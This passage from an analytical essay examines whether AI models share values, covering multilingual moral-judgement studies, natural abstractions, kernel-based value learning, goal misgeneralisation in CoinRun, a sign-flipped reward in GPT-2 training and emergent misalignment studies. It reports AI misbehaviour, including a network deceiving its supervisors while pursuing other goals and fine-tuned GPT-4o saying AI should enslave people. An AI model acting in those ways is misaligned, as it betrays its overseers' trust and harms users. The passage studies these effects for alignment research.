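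Huang and colleagues also gave both models and people a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how similar they are to various people, each described by what matters to them. Correlations between most pairs of models were again high, above 0.85. But the values that models declared in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those they chose in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't tell whether models are less consistent than people. The two tests may also measure different things, since someone can care about tradition and still find that it has little bearing on whether to refinance a loan.

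In a further test, four of the models correctly picked the option that expressed a named value 88.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell slightly when they had to answer as a person who held that value, with the largest average drop, 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' low preference for power, for example, is therefore not due to a failure to recognise it.

### The same dilemma in another language

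If models had one settled set of moral views, their verdicts shouldn't depend much on the language of the question. Farid and colleagues gave 13 open models the same kinds of moral problem in six languages and compared the models' verdicts with human ones. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how often the verdicts match. The table shows the results for UniMoral, a set of dilemmas that people had judged in each of the languages.

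| Language | Agreement with speakers' judgements |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Bad translation can't explain this pattern, because UniMoral exists natively in all six languages. On another dataset, judged by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese. Switching a model to a language therefore does not reliably make its answers reflect the views of the people who speak it.

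The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another language model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5 27B, the best performer. Arguments from consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were. This comparison covers one model, and an expert checked only 40 of the classifications, in English and Hindi.

These shifts are compatible with the near-identical profiles that Huang and colleagues found, because a profile adds up thousands of choices and many individual verdicts can change without affecting the totals. But the results limit what "the values of a model" can mean, since the same model may permit an action in one language and forbid it in another. It is less clear that the values themselves change. A model that understands Hindi poorly will misjudge more dilemmas whatever it values, and its mistakes will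 look like moral disagreement. Asking equally difficult non-moral questions in each language would show how much of the difference is due to comprehension.

### Where the agreement could come from

Models may agree about values because they learn from much of the same text, because their developers train them to be similar assistants, or because values have a structure that any capable learner would find. These explanations make different predictions, but all of them could be partly true.

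| Comparison | What it could show | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its post-trained version | Whether agreement exists before post-training | Cho and colleagues compared internal directions in three such pairs |
| Stages of a single training run | When moral directions appear | Reblitz-Richardson followed one OLMo model |
| Models from different countries | Whether developers' policies or national norms matter | Huang and colleagues compared American and Chinese models |
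| Matched models trained on text from different communities | Whether agreement survives without shared text | None of the studies discussed here |

The overlap between a model's internal concepts of value seems to come from learning to predict text. In the OLMo model, the average cosine between moral directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps of training on text, then declined slowly to 0.29. Post-training can't have caused this, since the model had none. Cho and colleagues likewise found that base models already confuse moral good with grammatical and economic good. They suspect this is because the word "good" has many uses, but they did not test it.

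However, they go too far in describing the confusion as equal before and after post-training, which is true of the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B but not of two layers in Mistral Small 24B. In one of those layers, the correlation between the moral and grammar scores differed by 1.07 between the two versions of the model. In the other, the correlation between the moral and price scores differed by 1.31. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs, so post-training must have reversed the relation in both layers. Post-training can evidently reorganise evaluative concepts that come from text.

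None of these studies has separated the causes of agreement in choices. Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement between their ten models to the training that developers use to instil acceptable values. But all ten models had such training, so the study has no comparison group, and people reached nearly the same average profile without it. The similarity between American and Chinese models doesn't identify the cause either, because both groups are trained on overlapping web text and built to be helpful assistants.

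Verbatim copying from that text is an unlikely explanation. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to their sources in training data and found a verbatim overlap of only about 3 per cent. Models could still absorb the same attitudes from different passages.

The idea that morality itself has a structure has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that people everywhere react to injury, broken promises and unfair shares, so any system that predicts human behaviour well benefits from representing these reactions. This applies the multitask argument of Huh and colleagues to people, and it is consistent with the models' close match to average human judgements. The stronger version is that there are moral facts which capable learners discover, as they might discover facts about physics. The present evidence does not favour the stronger version, because every model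 here learned about morality from human writing.

Matched models trained on text from communities with different norms would help to separate these possibilities. If the models still agreed on contested dilemmas, shared text could not fully explain the agreement. An easier step would be to give Huang and colleagues' dilemmas to base models and their post-trained versions. Base models are poor at following instructions and using rating scales, as Cho and colleagues note, but researchers can compare the probabilities they assign to each option as a continuation of the text. If base models already have the same profile, their agreement comes from the text or what it describes, whereas if the profiles converge only after post-training, the agreement comes from post-training.

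## Whether a shared concept becomes a shared goal

Suppose two medical robots represent every outcome s by the same pair of numbers, f(s), for the patient's health and the cost of treatment. Each robot ranks outcomes by a utility, which is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Robot A's utility is w · f(s) with w = (2, −1), so it favours health and avoids cost. Robot B has the opposite weights, −w = (−2, 1).

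| Outcome | f(s) | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured at modest cost | (2, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Improved at high cost | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Made worse at modest cost | (−1, 1) | −3 | 3 |

Robot A tries to cure the patient, and Robot B tries to make the patient worse. The kernel is identical for both robots because it contains only inner products of their shared representation f, such as (2, 1) · (1, 2) = 4. Every similarity score between them is therefore perfect and cannot show that their goals are opposite. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, such pairs are possible at almost any level of intelligence.

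Adding the utility itself to the representation doesn't help. The kernel would then also include products of two utilities, but these are equal for both robots, as with 3 × 3 for Robot A and (−3) × (−3) for Robot B. Linear prediction doesn't distinguish the robots either, because a regression can turn one robot's utility into the other's with a weight of −1.

The argument assumes that both robots keep the same f, but training for a goal also shapes a network's representation. Suppose a later layer has a neuron that responds to the utility and outputs zero when the utility is negative. Its responses to the three outcomes are 3, 0 and 0 in Robot A and 0, 0 and 3 in Robot B, and the CKA between them is only 0.25. An agent also sees more of the outcomes it seeks, so it may learn to distinguish them more finely. Different goals can therefore make later layers differ, but a low CKA between them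 wouldn't identify the goals as the cause, because later layers differ between networks for many other reasons.

A shared representation restricts goals a little. In the example, f(worse) = f(improved) − f(cured), so the utilities must obey the same equation, and no robot of this kind could give all three outcomes a utility of 1. But if the vectors for the outcomes are linearly independent, any list of utilities can be produced by some choice of weights. A layer with thousands of neurons has enough dimensions for thousands of linearly independent vectors.

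### Natural abstractions

Even if a representation permits almost any goal, it can make some goals much easier to learn than others. If a network already had a simple representation of what people value, developers might only need to train it to act on that representation. John Wentworth gave an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

He starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different systems learn the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise in the air soon obscures their effects, but the tree's size and species can make a difference. A system that has to predict the world with limited memory will therefore tend to keep information like size and species and drop details like molecular positions.

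One theorem makes this more precise. Let X₀ be the state of the tree, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the states of its surroundings at growing distances, each depending on the tree only through the one before. The information I that these states carry about the tree can then only fall:

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that keeps falling but can't go below zero must level off. From then on, each step passes on nearly all the information it receives. This surviving information is Wentworth's candidate for a natural abstraction. He later described it as redundant information, which one can recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can work out a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, but not the path of one particular atom.

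In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work and proved some of its claims more formally. They found that the theorems do not establish the main hypothesis, because they don't show that the surviving summaries are small or that real systems learn them. The theorem above also concerns the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but makes no difference in another galaxy, so it isn't an abstraction in that limit.

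They also object that the result depends on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. But one can also describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and these two numbers may share no information. Finally, the theorems measure how much information there is, regardless of whether anyone can use it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key.

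Wentworth accepted most of these criticisms. He replied to the one about the choice of description that physical influences act locally, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, only one to ten full-time researchers work on the programme. It lists later theoretical work, including a paper on variables that stay stable across different ways of describing the world. The hypothesis is plausible for things like trees, which many networks represent, but theory alone doesn't show how far it extends.

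Human values are less obviously natural abstractions. Wentworth compares them to the branching pattern of a tree, which is a property of a thing rather than a thing itself. In 2020 he estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained to predict would have a simple representation of human values. He has since explained that he meant the things people care about more than the values themselves. A network could represent friendship, health and money clearly without any simple representation of how much people care about each.

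### Training a network to use a concept it already has

A system can contain a concept without anyone being able to find it. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain all there is to know about that person's values, but nobody could point to where the simulation represents them. Finding concepts in neural networks is more promising, because the networks often represent something like "tree" with a single neuron or direction.

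Wentworth imagines a network that first learns to predict the world and then trains on data about what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour. The ratings are only a proxy for people's values, because raters make mistakes and overlook things. But if the network already has a concept of human values, using that concept may be the easiest way to get good ratings. The network could then learn to serve people's real values even though the ratings are flawed.

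*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) suggests why this might take little data. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn what one is from a few examples, because they already know about fruit and share a world with the speaker. Explaining a horse to people who have never seen one takes much longer. Hu argues that a small "seed" of information can pick out a whole concept when two agents have similar experience and build concepts in the same way. Convergence would then be useful for communicating what people value. But Hu's argument is about identifying concepts, and someone can know which fruit is an avocado without wanting to eat it.

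The plan also requires data of the right quality, neither too poor nor too good. Suppose that 3 per cent of a network's answers look helpful to raters but aren't. Two concepts could then explain the ratings, "helpful" and "looks helpful to a rater". In a sample of 20 answers, the two have a 54 per cent chance of never differing, so the network might learn either. In a sample of 10,000, they differ on about 300 answers, and "looks helpful" fits the ratings better on each of them. Wentworth acknowledges that the right range of quality may not exist.

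He guessed that the plan had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the network has a simple representation of human values, and about a 10 per cent chance overall. For later generations of AI systems, he thought it might be half that. Since then, models have closely reproduced average human moral judgements. This makes it more plausible that a network has such a representation, but it is little evidence about whether the plan would then work.

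### Human-like representations and learning values

People and machines may need to share concepts before they can share values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for this order with the example of young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child who both want to share juice fairly can still disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

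Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether representations that resemble people's make values easier to learn. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." One group of 200 people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. The experiment had three steps:

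1. Take the similarities between the 50 actions from a language model and freeze them as the kernel of a simple learning program.
2. Offer the program ten actions at a time from a set of 25. It picks one and receives people's average rating of it, plus a little noise. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Stop the learning and test the program on the other 25 actions.

Across 20 models, the correlation between the model's similarity judgements and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Programs with more human-like kernels tended to choose better actions in the final test. The correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. More human-like kernels had no significant benefit when the program had to learn how difficult an action is, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult.

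While still learning morality, programs with more human-like kernels chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were just under the cut-off, and that the same programs chose far fewer very bad actions.

The control was a comparison between the human similarity judgements and a kernel based only on the length of each description. The table shows the results during learning.

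| Kernel | Average morality rating | Actions rated below 50 for morality | Average score when the reward is length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgements | 80.0 | 38 of 1,000 | 70.2 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 of 1,000 | 80.4 |

The human kernel is much better for learning morality, and the length kernel is better for learning length. This supports the modest claim that a representation helps with a goal if it groups the things that matter for that goal. However, the study used only 50 actions from one dataset, and its ratings came from English speakers in the United States. Its significance levels also seem to have been calculated by treating the 100 runs of each language model as separate evidence, although there were only 20 models.

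The same mathematics explains why a human-like representation isn't enough. For one of the programs, the predicted ratings of new actions are

predictions = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

where K holds the similarities among the actions already tried, K* those between tried and new actions, and y the ratings received so far. If someone reverses the sign of every rating in y, every prediction reverses too. A program with a human-like kernel would therefore learn the opposite of human morality just as well from the same examples. In the experiment, the values came entirely from the feedback. Wynn and colleagues themselves call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)".

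They also ran a version of the task with nine large language models. Human-likeness correlated only weakly with average rating (0.10) and with the number of immoral choices (−0.16). Most models averaged fewer than one immoral choice, probably because their training had already taught them ordinary moral preferences, so the task left little room for differences.

### Why a concept may not become the goal

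A network could use its concept of human values to predict what its supervisors will approve of while it pursues something else, much as a con artist uses an accurate idea of what the victim wants. Wentworth considers deception the most likely way for his plan to fail. He includes the case where the system has no intent to deceive, but training favours whatever looks right to the people checking it.

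Training data also rarely single out one concept. Rane and colleagues use a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits won't show which is meant. During training, people's wellbeing may likewise coincide with their smiles, their stated opinions and the number of times they press a reward button.

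A more accurate model of the world doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it probably represents the smiles and the button more accurately too. Convergence on a rich representation therefore makes the right concept more likely to be available, but it also adds more precise alternatives. Defenders can reply that "what people value" may be simpler or more widely useful than its rivals, so that training favours it, but this is an empirical question.

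A third difficulty arises when a system searches hard for the plan that scores highest on its concept of value. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and value and error are normally distributed with the same spread. Across all plans, score and value correlate at 0.71. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, the expected value of that plan is also 71 per cent of the best plan's, so rough agreement can be good enough.

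An approximately shared concept stops being good enough as a goal if a few of its errors are very large, because a thorough search will find them. The search for model metamers found such errors in vision and hearing models. Vision and language models also lose agreement at fine grain, which is a related reason for caution, though those tests didn't involve values or a search for extreme cases.

### A coin at the end of the level

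In 2022 Langosco and colleagues showed how an ambiguous reward can produce the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the far right, often missing the coin on the way. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

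Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the agents made the mistake less often, which is good evidence that the ambiguity caused it.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Wentworth's argument because the agents started from random weights. They had no existing concept of a coin that training could reuse, let alone one of what the designers wanted. A more direct test would be to take a network that already represents coins and level endings equally well, train it with the same ambiguous reward, and check which of the two it pursues.

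### A reversed reward

A programming error that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019 comes close to the example of the two robots. They were training GPT-2 to write continuations that people would rate highly. A separate model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions served as GPT-2's reward. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of this reward.

Such an error would normally produce gibberish, but this one also affected a second term in the objective, so the text remained fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished.

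GPT-2 could already write both acceptable and explicit text, and the reward model had learned which of them people preferred. That was enough for training to make the output as bad as possible once the sign of the reward was flipped. The episode shows that training can direct existing knowledge towards opposite ends. It doesn't show how similar GPT-2's representations would have been to those of a correctly trained copy, because the flip was an accident and nobody compared them.

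### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising kind of reuse. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave people. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model did not. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values.

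The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security lesson. Since the code was the same, the important difference seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant. The training data fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a general habit of harming the user. GPT-4o apparently learned the general habit to some extent, as if training had strengthened an existing concept of bad behaviour.

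Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a concept in versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice. The difference in average activity between misaligned and aligned answers pointed in nearly the same direction in each version. A direction from one version could also be used to suppress misaligned answers in another.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the direction from the activity at every layer cut misaligned answers in one version from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing it only from what the fine-tuned weights add to the activity cut them to 13 per cent. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly produces activity along the direction indirectly, by making some other change that later layers of the original network turn into that activity. If so, the link between that change and broadly bad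 behaviour existed before fine-tuning.

A concept can have more than one dimension even when a single direction is effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that fine-tuning uses a group of directions that the model already had for the kind of character it plays. But it cautions that one of the results indicating that such structure exists before fine-tuning comes from a study that included no fine-tuned models.

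Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide further evidence of an earlier origin. They used the activity that test questions produced in models before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. This worked both for models that had only learned to predict text and for their chat versions. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

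The similarity extends to particular parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each output moved the original's activity towards misalignment. Attention heads are the components that move information between parts of a text. Some of the important heads were in the same places across the fine-tuned versions, and activity from three of these places could partly replace the corresponding activity in another version.

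This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses evaluative structure, but weak evidence that independent networks converge. Fine-tuned versions of one model start with the same weights, so they could share a direction that no other model has. To test for convergence, researchers would have to find the direction in one model, translate it into a separately trained model and check whether removing it there has the same effect.

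*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A direction that separates good from bad answers might therefore also reflect length or style, unless researchers control for them.

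If the result holds up, it helps both sides of the argument. It supports Wentworth's idea that a small amount of training can pick out a broad evaluative concept already present in a network. It also shows that developers may pick out a concept they did not intend, since nobody set out to make GPT-4o hostile in general. But most of these studies measure answers to questions, and a model that praises tyranny in a conversation may not consistently act to bring it about in different situations. These results therefore show a change in character more clearly than a change in goals.

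### The brain's valuation circuits

Most comparisons with the brain use recordings from visual or language areas, not from the circuits that neuroscientists associate with value. Those circuits include dopamine cells deep in the midbrain. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that the activity of these cells resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method for training machines by reward:

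δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward expected from a state onwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The signal is positive when things turn out better than expected. This striking similarity between brains and machines is in how they learn. The formula works for any r, so a rat that learns from food and a program that learns from points in a game can use the same rule and have entirely different goals.

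In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume, and a "steering subsystem", which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his account, the learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world over a lifetime. The steering subsystem contains innate circuits for drives such as hunger and pain avoidance, and its signals train the rest of the brain to value some thoughts and actions over others.

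If Byrnes is right, engineers could build a system with a cortex-like model of the world but no human drives. A close match with the cortex would then show that a network understands the world somewhat as people do, but its goals would depend on whatever replaced the steering subsystem. In the example of the two robots, the cortex would supply much of f, and the steering subsystem would largely determine w.

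The division may be less sharp than this. When people choose between options, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum tracks how much they value each one, and Byrnes places both areas in the learning subsystem. Even if these areas learn the values from steering signals, as he could reply, recordings from them would still contain information about a person's goals, which a comparison with a network could in principle detect.

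Another objection is that the cortex may start with more structure than Byrnes assumes. Many developmental psychologists think infants have some built-in understanding of objects and people. If so, experience of the same world wouldn't be the only reason people's concepts are alike, and an artificial network might lack part of what people share.

People also pursue goals that no simple drive specifies, such as fasting in protest at an injustice. To produce such a goal, innate circuits must somehow connect with the learned concept of injustice. Byrnes considers how this happens for social drives an open problem. If the connection depends on how the cortex represents other people, a shared model of the world could influence goals more than his division suggests.

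Experiments on choice could test this more directly than current benchmarks do. For example, researchers could record from the brain's valuation areas while people choose between the same foods before and after a meal. A network that only represented the foods could not predict how the responses change with hunger.
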